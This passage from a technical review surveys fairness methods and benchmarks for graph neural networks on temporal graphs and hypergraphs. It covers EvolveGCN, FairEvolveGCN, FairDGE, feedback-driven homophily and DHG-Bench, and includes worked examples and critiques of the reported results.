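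Some methods could also run on the typed graph itself. As with users and films, FairGNN's adversary and InFoRM's penalty could work on the people's embeddings alone, which here would come from an RGCN. FairSIN's correction would work only for people who have neighbours from another group, and in a knowledge graph those neighbours may include few people outside their families.

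## What exists for graphs that change over time?

Most fairness methods treat all the edges in a graph as if they existed at once, even though payments, purchases and friendships begin at particular times. Fairness work on temporal graphs began around 2022, and only part of it concerns demographic groups.

### Snapshots and streams

Researchers store temporal graphs as either snapshots or streams. Snapshots are a series of ordinary graphs, for example one per week. A stream is a list of timed events, such as a payment from Ana to Ben at 10:04 on Monday.

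Snapshots lose the order of events within each period. A weekly snapshot looks the same whether Ana paid Ben before or after Ben paid Carl, but Ana's money can have reached Carl only if she paid Ben first. *TGEditor*, a paper on financial transaction networks, points out that transactions happen in continuous time, while existing work often uses snapshots of one fixed length. Shorter snapshots keep more of the order, but each one has fewer edges to learn from.

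EvolveGCN, a popular dynamic GNN, works on snapshots. It runs a GCN on each one with slightly different weights. A recurrent neural network (RNN), which processes a sequence step by step, computes the new weights from the old ones:

$$W_t = \mathrm{RNN}(W_{t-1}), \qquad H_t = \mathrm{GCN}(A_t, X_t;\, W_t)$$

Here $A_t$ and $X_t$ are the edges and features in snapshot $t$, and $H_t$ contains the embeddings. This version is called EvolveGCN-O. EvolveGCN-H also gives the RNN a summary of the current nodes, so the weights can adapt to the current graph. Both versions store past information in the weights, so they can handle a customer who first appears in the latest snapshot. Other models run one GNN on every snapshot and pass each node's sequence of embeddings to an RNN, which stores a separate history for each node.

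### Fair in each period but not overall

Suppose a bank accepts 80% of applicants in period 1 and 20% in period 2, whatever their group:

| | Applicants from A | Accepted | Applicants from B | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 90 | 72 | 10 | 8 |
| Period 2 | 10 | 2 | 90 | 18 |
| Both periods | 100 | 74 | 100 | 26 |

$\Delta_{SP}$ is zero in each period but 0.48 over both periods, so a method that penalises the gap in each snapshot would have nothing to correct.

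Overall acceptance rates can also be equal when each period is very unfair. If both groups send 50 applicants in each period, and the bank accepts 80% of A and 20% of B in period 1, then 20% of A and 80% of B in period 2, each group's overall rate is 50%.

Whether the overall gap in the table is unfair depends on why the bank became stricter. A rise in interest rates might justify the gap. If the bank became stricter because more people from B were applying, the equal rates within each period would hide discrimination. A designer therefore has to choose how long a period to measure fairness over, and it makes sense to report results for more than one length.

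### Comparing people across time

Individual fairness methods need a rule for comparing people who apply at different times. Song, Ma and King, in *Individual Fairness in Dynamic Financial Networks* (2022), extend InFoRM's limit on how differently a model may treat similar people:

$$\lVert \hat{y}_{u,t'} - \hat{y}_{v,t} \rVert^2 \leq \frac{\epsilon\, e^{\,t-t'}}{S_{t',t}[u,v]} \qquad \text{for } 0 \leq t-t' \leq K$$

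Here $\hat{y}_{u,t'}$ is the prediction for person $u$ in an earlier snapshot $t'$, and $S_{t',t}[u,v]$ is the similarity between $u$ at that time and $v$ now. The limit loosens by a factor of about 2.7 with each snapshot that separates $t'$ from $t$. For example, if Ana got a loan several years ago, the bank may reject Ben today on the same income, because average incomes may have risen since. With $K = 0$, the rule compares only people in the same snapshot, as InFoRM does.

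The penalty adds a time weight of $e^{-(t-t')}$ to InFoRM's, which is 0.37 for one snapshot back, 0.14 for two and 0.05 for three. Song and colleagues suggest $K = 3$ for training, so with weekly snapshots the penalty excludes anything more than three weeks old. Switching to monthly snapshots would change which people the penalty compares, even if the people themselves had not changed. The penalty also pulls new predictions towards old ones, so if a model wrongly rejected certain applicants last week, the penalty pushes it towards rejecting similar applicants this week.

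The training formula doesn't match this penalty for comparisons between snapshots because it reuses InFoRM's matrix form, which is valid only when both sets of predictions are the same. Suppose two people have a similarity of 1 in every comparison, and their scores were 0 and 1 last week and are 1 and 0 this week. Before time weighting, the penalty for comparing the two weeks is 1, but the training formula gives −1. It therefore rewards the swap, although the comparison within the current week outweighs that reward in this example.

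The experiments used records of who trusts whom on two Bitcoin trading platforms from 2010 to 2016. Bitcoin-OTC has 5,811 users and 35,592 edges in 279 weekly snapshots, and Bitcoin-Alpha has 3,783 users and 24,186 edges in 274. The task was to predict the next week's edges by ranking each real edge against 1,000 random ones. The table gives accuracy as MRR and the unfairness penalty relative to the lowest penalty on the same dataset.

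| Model | Bitcoin-OTC | Bitcoin-Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| EvolveGCN-H | 0.069 / 1.33 | 0.110 / 1.20 |
| With the fairness penalty | 0.071 / 1.09 | 0.109 / 1.13 |
| EvolveGCN-O | 0.097 / 1.26 | 0.119 / 1.20 |
| With the fairness penalty | 0.095 / 1.00 | 0.118 / 1.00 |

Unfairness fell by 6% to 21% and accuracy barely changed. Song and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and don't report how much the results varied between runs. They also don't explain how they computed similarity, or how they applied a penalty designed for one output per person to a task with one output per pair.

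Chen and colleagues list this method as FairEvolveGCN. *Towards Fair Financial Services for All*, a follow-up by Song, Zhang and King, applies individual fairness to loan approval on transaction networks and measures fairness with NDCG@k, as REDRESS does.

### FairDGE: nodes that gain or lose connections

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Structure Fairness in Dynamic Graph Embedding*, introduced FairDGE, which aims at a form of degree fairness. It sorts nodes by how their number of edges develops. In six months of Amazon book data, split into two halves with a threshold of 10 edges, the groups were:

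| Group | Share of nodes | Average edges, first half → second half |
|---|---|---|
| Stay below the threshold | 90.7% | 1.2 → 0.9 |
| Rise above it | 7.0% | 0.9 → 9.3 |
| Fall below it | 1.5% | 16.4 → 3.4 |
| Stay above it | 0.9% | 29.6 → 23.2 |

FairDGE merges the last two groups into one, called "starting from head". Li and colleagues argue that ordinary degree fairness would recommend every obscure book, including bad ones, as often as the popular books. They want to help only the rising books, which readers are beginning to like.

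The method has four parts:

1. A GNN embeds each snapshot and an RNN follows the embeddings over time. Two other networks summarise the long-term and short-term changes in each node's number of edges.
2. A classifier learns to predict each node's group from the combined embedding.
3. A contrastive loss pulls together the embeddings of nodes in the same group and pushes apart those of different groups. Li and colleagues expect this to help the nodes that stay below the threshold.
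4. A fairness loss penalises the difference in prediction error between rising nodes and those that started high.

The fairness loss leaves out nodes that stay below the threshold, about 91% of those in the Amazon data. Li and colleagues exclude them because equalising quality across all nodes would lower it for the other groups.

FairDGE was tested on recommendation with three user–item graphs, which are bipartite as well as temporal. Amazon Books has 72,317 edges in 5 snapshots, MovieLens has 477,419 in 15, and GoodReads has 1,084,781 in 15. The table gives the share of users whose last item appeared in their top 20 recommendations, followed by a fairness score called rND, for which lower is better.

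| Method | Amazon Books | MovieLens | GoodReads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 7.3% / 0.26 | 9.0% / 0.54 | 6.4% / 0.69 |
| EvolveGCN | 5.3% / 0.26 | 17.1% / 0.53 | 6.5% / 0.55 |
| FairGNN | 17.9% / 0.25 | 17.8% / 0.67 | 7.0% / 0.71 |
| FairVGNN | 17.4% / 0.25 | 13.9% / 0.58 | 8.5% / 0.64 |
| FairDGE | 20.1% / 0.21 | 26.3% / 0.18 | 10.3% / 0.35 |

FairDGE was the most accurate and had the best rND on all three. FairGNN and FairVGNN are weak baselines for fairness here because they were built to hide a demographic attribute in a graph that doesn't change.

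The rND score compares the share of rising nodes in the top $k$ recommendations with their share of the whole graph, for nine values of $k$ from 1 to 100, and gives more weight to short lists. It measures exposure, whereas the fairness loss equalises prediction error. The printed formula divides by $\log_2 k$, which is zero when $k$ is 1, so the code must use something else. On a version without the extra weight for short lists, FairDGE beat the best competitor by only 0.6% to 3.3%, so most of its advantage is at the very top of the list.

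Removing FairDGE's fairness loss on Amazon Books raised rND from 0.21 to 0.27 and cut the share of users with a hit from 20.3% to 14.0%. Adding the same loss to other methods usually changed their accuracy only slightly, so its large effect on accuracy seems specific to FairDGE.

None of this is demographic fairness. A recommender could serve women much worse than men and still get a perfect rND.

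### When predictions change the network

A friend recommender affects which friendships form and is later trained on those friendships. In *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution* (March 2026), Perez, Romero and colleagues tried to separate choice homophily, which comes from people's own characteristics and preferences, from induced homophily, which comes from the network and from algorithms that determine whom people meet.

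Their model is a Hawkes process, a model of event streams in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. For links between groups $i$ and $j$, the rate at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_{ij}(t) = \mu_{ij} + \sum_{(k,l)} \int_0^t \alpha_{(i,j),(k,l)}\, e^{-\beta(t-s)}\, dN_{kl}(s)$$

where $\mu_{ij}$ is the baseline rate, $N_{kl}$ counts past links between groups $k$ and $l$, $\alpha$ is the strength of their influence and $\beta$ is how quickly it fades. The baseline represents choice, and the rest represents feedback.

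In the experiments, each kind of link affects only the rate at which links of the same kind form, so the long-run rate is $\mu/(1-\alpha/\beta)$. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and, without feedback, one within-group link and one between-group link would form each day. If $\alpha$ is 0.75 within groups and 0.5 between them, the long-run rates are 4 and 2 links per day. The within-group share rises from 50% to 67%, although nobody's preferences have changed. If $\alpha$ reaches $\beta$, the rate grows without limit.

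Perez and colleagues measure bias as the within-group share of the current rates of link formation. The usual measure is the within-group share of all links so far, which reacts slowly to change. For example, if 50% of new links were within groups for 500 days and 80% were for the next 10, with the same number of new links each day, the cumulative share would be only 51%.

Perez and colleagues simulated a network of 300 people in three groups. At first, the simulation suggested contacts based on traits unrelated to group, and people were more likely to accept contacts from some groups than others. From step 200, a link prediction model chose three suggestions for each active person. They either trained the model once or retrained it halfway through, and averaged the results over ten runs. UGE is a fairness method that tries to keep group information out of a GCN's embeddings.

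| Model | Within-group share: trained once | Retrained | Dyadic ΔSP: trained once | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| CrossWalk | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| UGE | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| DeBayes | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Node2vec | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| FairDrop | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Retraining the GCN on a network that it had helped to shape made both measures worse. Perez and colleagues conclude that retraining amplifies homophily when there is no fairness constraint, but node2vec, which has no such constraint, barely changed, and CrossWalk, a fairness method, got worse by more than the GCN did. The appendix describes CrossWalk as treating all pairs of groups nearly alike and UGE as favouring links within groups as much as the GCN does. That conflicts with the paper's table of results, so the results for those two methods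 are doubtful.

The study also covers 581,443 retweet links among 70,384 German Twitter accounts in 2021. The within-group share was high throughout and peaked in July, two months before the federal election. It was high partly because Perez and colleagues grouped accounts that often retweeted one another into communities, then labelled each community as left-wing or right-wing. They also estimate the baseline rate as the average number of events per unit of time. In a network that already has feedback, that average includes it, so the method would count some induced homophily as choice.

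The simulation still shows a weakness of one-off tests. A test before launch uses a graph that the model hasn't influenced yet, so it can't detect an increase like the GCN's. A test soon after launch can also mislead, because the network takes time to settle. With $\beta = 1$ per day, the settling time is about $1/(1-\alpha)$ days, which is 2 days if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and 10 days if it is 0.9. Perez and colleagues point out that fairness methods that encourage links between groups also add feedback, so their effects may take longer to judge. A platform should therefore repeat its fairness tests after each retraining and again once the rates have settled.

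### Demographic groups

*Track and Tweak* (Song, Li et al., 2025) describes itself as the first work on group fairness for temporal graphs. Its simpler method, FTGNN-R, adds a fixed fairness penalty to a temporal GNN. FTGNN-M estimates the model's unfairness while the model runs, identifies the embedding coordinates that cause it, and adjusts only the related parameters. The paper reports that FTGNN-M did well on both accuracy and fairness on five transaction networks. Its motivating example is loan approval. A bank can compute $\Delta_{SP}$ immediately, but $\Delta_{EO}$ requires knowing who repaid, which may take years and so limits real-time monitoring.

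Earlier work touched on group fairness in changing graphs. *Ensuring User-side Fairness in Dynamic Recommender Systems* (2023) found that training on more recent data improved film recommendations, but the gap in recommendation quality between men and women stayed relatively large. *Fairness-Aware Clique-Preserving Spectral Clustering of Temporal Graphs* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents a clustering method that combines fairness with keeping tightly connected groups, such as triangles, together. It uses spectral clustering rather than a GNN.

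*Fair Minimum Labeling* (2025) addresses the different problem of choosing when to activate edges so that each group can be reached at low cost. It does not involve predictions about people.

### Forecasts for places

In spatio-temporal forecasting, the nodes are usually places or road sensors, and the model predicts a quantity such as traffic or bicycle demand. A place has no gender or race, so researchers compare regions, or neighbourhoods with different populations. *FairTP* (2024) does this for traffic and considers fairness over a period instead of at single moments. *Mitigating Spatial Disparity in Urban Prediction Using Residual-Aware Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses Chicago as its case study, and *Toward Equitable Low-Carbon Mobility* (2026) forecasts demand for bike-sharing systems that are expanding into new areas.

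Equal errors may not ensure fairness here. If a model predicts ten bicycles too many in one neighbourhood and ten too few in another, the absolute errors are equal, but only the second neighbourhood runs short. Past demand is also a poor guide to need where there were few bicycles to rent. And equal service between neighbourhoods doesn't guarantee equal service for the groups within each one.

### Fraud detection

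Fraud detection is a natural use for temporal graphs, but there is little evidence on fairness. *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* (2024) audited LightGBM classifiers, which take tables rather than graphs as input, trained on public transaction data. In *FedFairGNN*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) train a GNN across three simulated organisations and report much lower demographic disparity on YelpChi, Amazon and Elliptic. Elliptic is a graph of Bitcoin transactions with time steps, but it doesn't record anyone's gender or age, so results on it are weak evidence about demographic groups.

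### Which tasks have no method

| Task on a temporal graph | Individual fairness | Demographic group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Node classification | *Towards Fair Financial Services for All* | FTGNN-R and FTGNN-M, motivated by loan approval |
| Link prediction between people | FairEvolveGCN | None found |
| Recommendation | None found | Work on the gap between men and women |
| Forecasting for places | None found | Between regions or neighbourhoods, not individuals |
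| Clustering | None found | Spectral method only |
| Link classification | None found | None found |
| Graph classification | None found | None found |

Dyadic fairness is the most surprising gap in work on graphs that change over time, since it is meaningful in any snapshot of a social network. Perez and colleagues applied methods for static graphs to a changing network, but none of those methods uses edge times.

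Some methods for static graphs could run on snapshots. For example, FairGNN's adversary could work on EvolveGCN's embeddings, although this would only make each snapshot fair and not the whole period. Methods that correct a node using its neighbours would be harder to use because snapshots can have few edges. An average weekly snapshot of Bitcoin-OTC has about 128 edges, so at most 256 of its 5,811 users, or 4%, have a neighbour. FairSIN would have to estimate the missing neighbours for nearly everyone else.

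## What exists for hypergraphs?

Every edge in the graphs discussed so far joins two nodes. Group events, such as a meeting of ten people, fit more naturally into a hypergraph, where one hyperedge can contain everyone who attended. Researchers have measured the fairness of hypergraph neural networks, but as of 6 December 2026, a few searches of preprints and the web had found no method built to reduce demographic bias in these networks.

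### Message passing through a group

In a hypergraph, message passing takes two steps. Each hyperedge combines the representations of its members, and each node then combines the results from the hyperedges it belongs to. If both steps take averages, the formulas are

$$z_e = \frac{1}{|e|}\sum_{u \in e} h_u, \qquad h_v' = \phi\Big(h_v,\; \frac{1}{|E(v)|}\sum_{e \in E(v)} z_e\Big)$$

where $z_e$ is the summary of hyperedge $e$, $|e|$ is its number of members, and $E(v)$ is the set of hyperedges that contain node $v$.

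Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl share a group chat and have 8, 0 and 0 late payments. The chat's summary is their average, 2.67. If $\phi$ averages this with each person's own number, Ana gets 5.33 and the other two get 1.33. Ana's record affects Carl's number after one round, whereas it took two in the earlier friendship network.

All members of a hyperedge receive the same summary, which limits what it can reveal about each of them. The feature from the earlier example averages +0.5 in one group and −0.5 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 1. If a meeting has eight people from one group and two from the other, the sign of their average feature reveals the majority group about 83% of the time. When it does, it still gives the wrong group for the two people in the minority. Overall, this method guesses a member's group correctly about 70% of the time, hardly better than the 69% from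 using the person's own feature.

Several meetings reveal more. If someone attends five independent meetings of this kind and has an 80% chance of being in the majority at each, a majority vote over the five averages is right about 83% of the time.

### Replacing a group with pairs

Clique expansion replaces each hyperedge with ordinary edges between all its members, so that any GNN can use the data. A hyperedge with 100 members becomes 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 edges. The expansion also loses the record of who met as a group.

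Expansion also gives large groups more influence. Suppose Ana is in one chat with two close friends and another with 99 colleagues. In the two-step formula, each chat counts for half of the combined message. If a GNN averages over the expanded edges instead, the two friends together count for about 2%. This could matter for fairness if people share a gender with their close friends more often than with their colleagues.

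Weighted edges can solve this second problem. When both steps are plain averages, the combined message is a weighted average over the members, which a weighted graph of pairs can reproduce exactly. Hyperedges give a network something that weighted pairs cannot only if it applies a non-linear function to each group. *Augmentations in Hypergraph Contrastive Learning* (Wei, You and colleagues, 2022) describes HGNN, an early hypergraph network, as using clique expansion.

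They also describe a lossless conversion in which each hyperedge becomes a node with an edge to each of its members. This produces a bipartite graph of people and groups, much like a graph of users and films. Clique expansion is the same operation as projecting this bipartite graph onto the people, which loses the information about which groups they shared.

The loss from expansion can be large. *DHG-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 hypergraph networks with two GNNs that run on the expanded graph. On data about products bought together at Walmart, a GCN on the expanded graph reached 70.4% accuracy, and the best hypergraph network reached 78.6%.

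### HyperGCL: fairness as a side effect

Wei and colleagues' HyperGCL aims to improve accuracy when few nodes have labels. It makes two altered copies of the hypergraph and computes embeddings from both. A contrastive loss makes a node's two embeddings more similar and the embeddings of different nodes less similar, while an ordinary loss trains the classifier.

The simplest effective alteration removes people from hyperedges at random. A more elaborate version learns which memberships to remove. It computes embeddings $z_v$ for nodes and $z_e$ for hyperedges, and turns each dot product $z_v \cdot z_e$ into a probability of keeping node $v$ in hyperedge $e$. This generator minimises

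$$L_{\text{gen}} - \beta L_{\text{con}}$$

where $L_{\text{gen}}$ is low when the generator reproduces the original hypergraph well, and $L_{\text{con}}$ is the contrastive loss. The minus sign rewards alterations that make the two copies hard to match, so the classifier has to rely on information that survives them.

Neither term uses a sensitive attribute. NIFTY also compares embeddings from altered copies, but it flips the sensitive attribute in some of them. HyperGCL doesn't, so its training isn't designed to remove information about gender or race.

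Wei and colleagues nevertheless measured fairness. They found no suitable hypergraph data, so they made hypergraphs from the German, Bail and Credit tables by joining the five most similar records into a hyperedge. They trained on 10% of the nodes and averaged over 20 splits. The table shows ΔSP and then ΔEO, in percent:

| Version | German | Bail | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrastive loss | 2.65 / 4.06 | 8.63 / 4.16 | 2.79 / 0.98 |
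| Random removal from hyperedges | 0.55 / 0.78 | 8.53 / 3.92 | 2.64 / 0.93 |
| Masked features | 3.03 / 5.07 | 8.49 / 3.49 | 2.84 / 1.38 |
| Learned removal | 0.95 / 0.47 | 8.51 / 3.13 | 2.58 / 0.81 |

The large improvement on German is probably not real progress, because the two versions with small gaps probably approved nearly every client, as FairVGNN did on the same data. Their F1 scores are 82.3% and 82.4%, and approving every client would give 82.4%. The gaps without the contrastive loss also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points for ΔSP.

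ΔSP barely changed on Bail and Credit. The best evidence for a benefit is the fall in ΔEO on Bail from 4.16% to 3.13%, which is unlikely to be due to chance over 20 splits. F1 there also fell slightly, from 89.8% to 89.2%.

### The DHG-Bench results

Li and colleagues describe DHG-Bench as the first benchmark to evaluate fairness in hypergraph learning. It covers node classification on hypergraph versions of the German, Bail and Credit datasets. They trained on half of the nodes, tested on a quarter, and ran every network five times. They also included an MLP, which ignores the hypergraph.

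The table gives accuracy, ΔSP and ΔEO in percent. The first three rows are the baselines, and "Memory" means the network ran out of memory.

| Network | German | Bail | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 67.7 / 1.8 / 2.6 | 89.4 / 6.2 / 1.8 | 79.7 / 3.4 / 2.1 |
| GCN on expanded graph | 69.6 / 6.2 / 6.5 | Memory | Memory |
| GAT on expanded graph | 69.1 / 9.0 / 8.5 | Memory | Memory |
| HGNN | 69.8 / 9.6 / 6.9 | 91.0 / 7.8 / 2.6 | 80.2 / 5.0 / 3.5 |
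| HyperGCN | 70.4 / 6.4 / 3.6 | 94.7 / 7.9 / 1.2 | 80.4 / 5.4 / 3.9 |
| HCHA | 70.6 / 9.4 / 6.7 | 91.5 / 7.6 / 1.4 | 80.1 / 3.6 / 2.5 |
| LEGCN | 70.9 / 7.5 / 3.3 | 95.0 / 7.9 / 1.3 | 80.5 / 4.3 / 3.2 |
| HyperND | 71.0 / 7.4 / 3.7 | 89.8 / 7.9 / 3.2 | 80.0 / 4.1 / 2.5 |
| PhenomNN | 71.0 / 3.5 / 1.6 | 91.7 / 10.8 / 1.9 | Memory |
| SheafHyperGNN | 70.6 / 8.1 / 5.2 | Memory | Memory |
| HJRL | 69.9 / 3.5 / 3.1 | Memory | Memory |
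| DPHGNN | 70.2 / 2.3 / 1.4 | 93.4 / 8.1 / 2.1 | Memory |
| TF-HNN | 70.5 / 5.3 / 4.2 | 95.3 / 8.0 / 1.0 | 80.5 / 4.9 / 3.4 |
| HNHN | 69.5 / 4.0 / 1.6 | 90.8 / 6.0 / 3.0 | 78.0 / 5.7 / 4.7 |
| UniGNN | 71.1 / 5.1 / 2.8 | 91.3 / 9.4 / 3.9 | 80.4 / 3.9 / 2.9 |
| AllSetTransformer | 70.5 / 4.5 / 3.5 | 96.3 / 8.4 / 2.0 | 80.4 / 4.5 / 3.4 |
| ED-HNN | 70.2 / 4.1 / 4.1 | 94.3 / 8.1 / 1.5 | Memory |
| HyperGT | 68.9 / 5.1 / 4.4 | 94.3 / 7.7 / 1.6 | 79.8 / 4.2 / 2.7 |
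| EHNN | 70.4 / 2.9 / 2.3 | 93.6 / 9.3 / 2.9 | 80.3 / 4.5 / 3.1 |
| T-HyperGNN | 71.2 / 9.0 / 6.8 | Memory | Memory |

Li and colleagues conclude that hypergraph networks tend to be more biased than the MLP, and that passing messages through groups may amplify bias. On German, for example, ΔSP is 1.78% for the MLP and 9.59% for HGNN. Across the three datasets, the MLP has the smaller ΔSP in 41 of 42 comparisons with a hypergraph network, with HNHN on Bail the only exception.

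The results for ΔEO are less consistent. The hypergraph network does better in ten of the 42 comparisons, four on German and six on Bail. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this measure "equalized odds" in the preprint of *DHG-Bench*, but their formula is the equal opportunity gap, so the benchmark doesn't compare false positive rates.

The German results are weak evidence for either side. A model that approved everyone would be 70.0% accurate, and none of the 20 networks exceeds that by more than 1.2 points. The test set has only 250 clients, and results vary widely between runs. EHNN's ΔSP is 2.9% (standard deviation 5.7 points), and HGNN's is 9.6% (standard deviation 3.5 points). On Credit, HCHA's ΔSP is only 0.15 points above the MLP's, far less than the spread between runs.

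Bail is more informative because the networks predict its labels well. The most accurate networks, which score 94% to 96%, have a ΔSP of about 8%. This suggests that the true labels differ between the groups by a similar amount. If so, the MLP's smaller ΔSP is partly due to its prediction errors. Five of the six networks with a lower ΔEO than the MLP are also at least 94% accurate, so better use of the hypergraph may have increased ΔSP while reducing ΔEO.

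No network was consistently fair. HCHA had the lowest ΔSP of the hypergraph networks on Credit and the second-highest on German. More runs would help separate real differences from chance. *Is There a Best Hypergraph Neural Network?* (Tynchenko, Kurashkin and colleagues, 2026) recomputed DHG-Bench's node classification accuracies with 20 runs instead of five, and could then distinguish 74% to 98% of the pairs of methods on each dataset. Extra runs matter more for the fairness gaps, because they vary more between runs relative to their size.

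### Are groups worse than pairs?

Testing whether hyperedges cause more bias than ordinary edges would requires comparing hypergraph networks with the baselines on the expanded graph, not with an MLP. Those baselines finished running only on the German dataset, where their ΔSP was 6.2% and 9.0%, within the range of the hypergraph networks.

The memory failures on Bail are surprising. Bail has 18,876 hyperedges, and if each has five or six members, expansion creates at most about 283,000 edges. The same GCN baseline ran on the Walmart data, where expansion produces at least 1.3 million pairs, counting repeats. The hyperedges in Bail may be larger than Wei and colleagues' description implies, or the software may store the expanded graph inefficiently.

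The hyperedges in these three datasets join similar records, as do the edges of the ordinary graphs made from the same tables, so none of them represents a group interaction.

DHG-Bench includes one social hypergraph that provides limited evidence about leakage. In its version of Pokec, each hyperedge contains a user's friends, and the task is to predict gender. The MLP was 59.6% accurate, the best hypergraph network was 59.7% accurate, and most of the others were slightly worse than the MLP. Friends therefore revealed almost nothing about gender beyond what the user's own profile did. However, this is only one network, and its hyperedges average 2.3 members, so most are hardly groups.

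### Predicting groups fairly

Hyperedge prediction means predicting whether a set of people will form a group, such as a project team. The searches in December 2026 found no fairness method for this task.

Dyadic fairness doesn't carry over directly to hypergraphs, because a team of four men and one woman is neither within one gender nor simply between two. If every mixed team counted as "between groups", a system that proposed 100 teams of four men and one woman would seem perfectly integrated, although women would get only 20% of the places.

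A better measure would compare the make-up of the teams with a target, as MORAL does for pairs. With two genders, a team of five has six possible make-ups, from zero women to five. A designer could also compare the average number of proposed teams that men and women belong to.

Computing rates over all possible groups would produce tiny gaps, as it does for pairs, but the problem is far worse for groups because there are so many more of them. A company with 1,000 employees has about 8 trillion possible teams of five. Tests therefore have to use a sample of the groups that never formed, and the result depends on the sample. Li and colleagues mix three sampling rules in their accuracy tests for this or a similar reason.

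Suitable data is also lacking. DHG-Bench tests hyperedge prediction on the Email-Enron network, which has 1,161 people and 49,724 timed hyperedges. A fairness test would also need a sensitive attribute for each person.

### Clustering and poorly connected nodes

Some work on hypergraph clustering uses "fair" to mean something other than fairness between demographic groups. In edge-coloured clustering, each hyperedge has a colour that represents a type of interaction, and the algorithm gives every node one colour. A hyperedge is satisfied if all its nodes get its colour. The usual goal is to minimise the number of unsatisfied hyperedges.

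*Edge-Colored Clustering in Hypergraphs* (2025) introduces a fair version of the clustering problem that minimises the largest number of unsatisfied hyperedges of any one colour. Suppose one solution leaves 90 red and 10 blue hyperedges unsatisfied and another leaves 55 of each. The first is better under the usual goal of minimising the total, but the second is better under the fair version. With two colours, the usual problem can be solved in polynomial time, but the fair version is already NP-hard. The paper also introduces a version that treats one colour specially, which can represent a protected type of interaction. Neither version requires a cluster to contain a fair share of women.

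*Hypergraph Clustering for Finding Diverse and Experienced Groups* (Amburg, Veldt and Benson, 2020) forms groups whose members have varied past experience. It explicitly defines diversity by experience instead of protected attributes, so a group made up entirely of men could count as diverse.

The balance constraint from fair spectral clustering would be a more direct starting point. It depends only on each node's group and cluster, so one could combine it with a hypergraph's Laplacian instead of an ordinary graph's.

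Nishide and Miwa (2026) address degree fairness in *Mitigating Degree Bias in Hypergraphs via Attribute-as-Structure*. They make attributes part of the hypergraph's structure, which gives the model more information about poorly connected nodes. They report better node classification, especially for those nodes. However, if gender were among the attributes, the method would connect people through it, much as a "has gender" fact does in a knowledge graph. Training also aligns each node's embedding with its attributes, which would probably make gender easier to infer from the embeddings.

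### Which existing methods could run

FairGNN's adversary could work on embeddings from any of the 17 networks in DHG-Bench, just as it could on embeddings of other types of graph. For each person, FairSIN's correction could use the average features of people from the other group who share a hyperedge with them. FairDrop would need a new rule, since a hyperedge with both men and women isn't a same-group edge. The rule could remove some members of the majority from a hyperedge, but this would change the record of who attended.

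InFoRM's penalty could also run unchanged, but German, Bail and Credit would be poor tests of it. Their hyperedges join similar people, so message passing already makes those people's embeddings more similar, and it would be hard to tell how much the penalty added.
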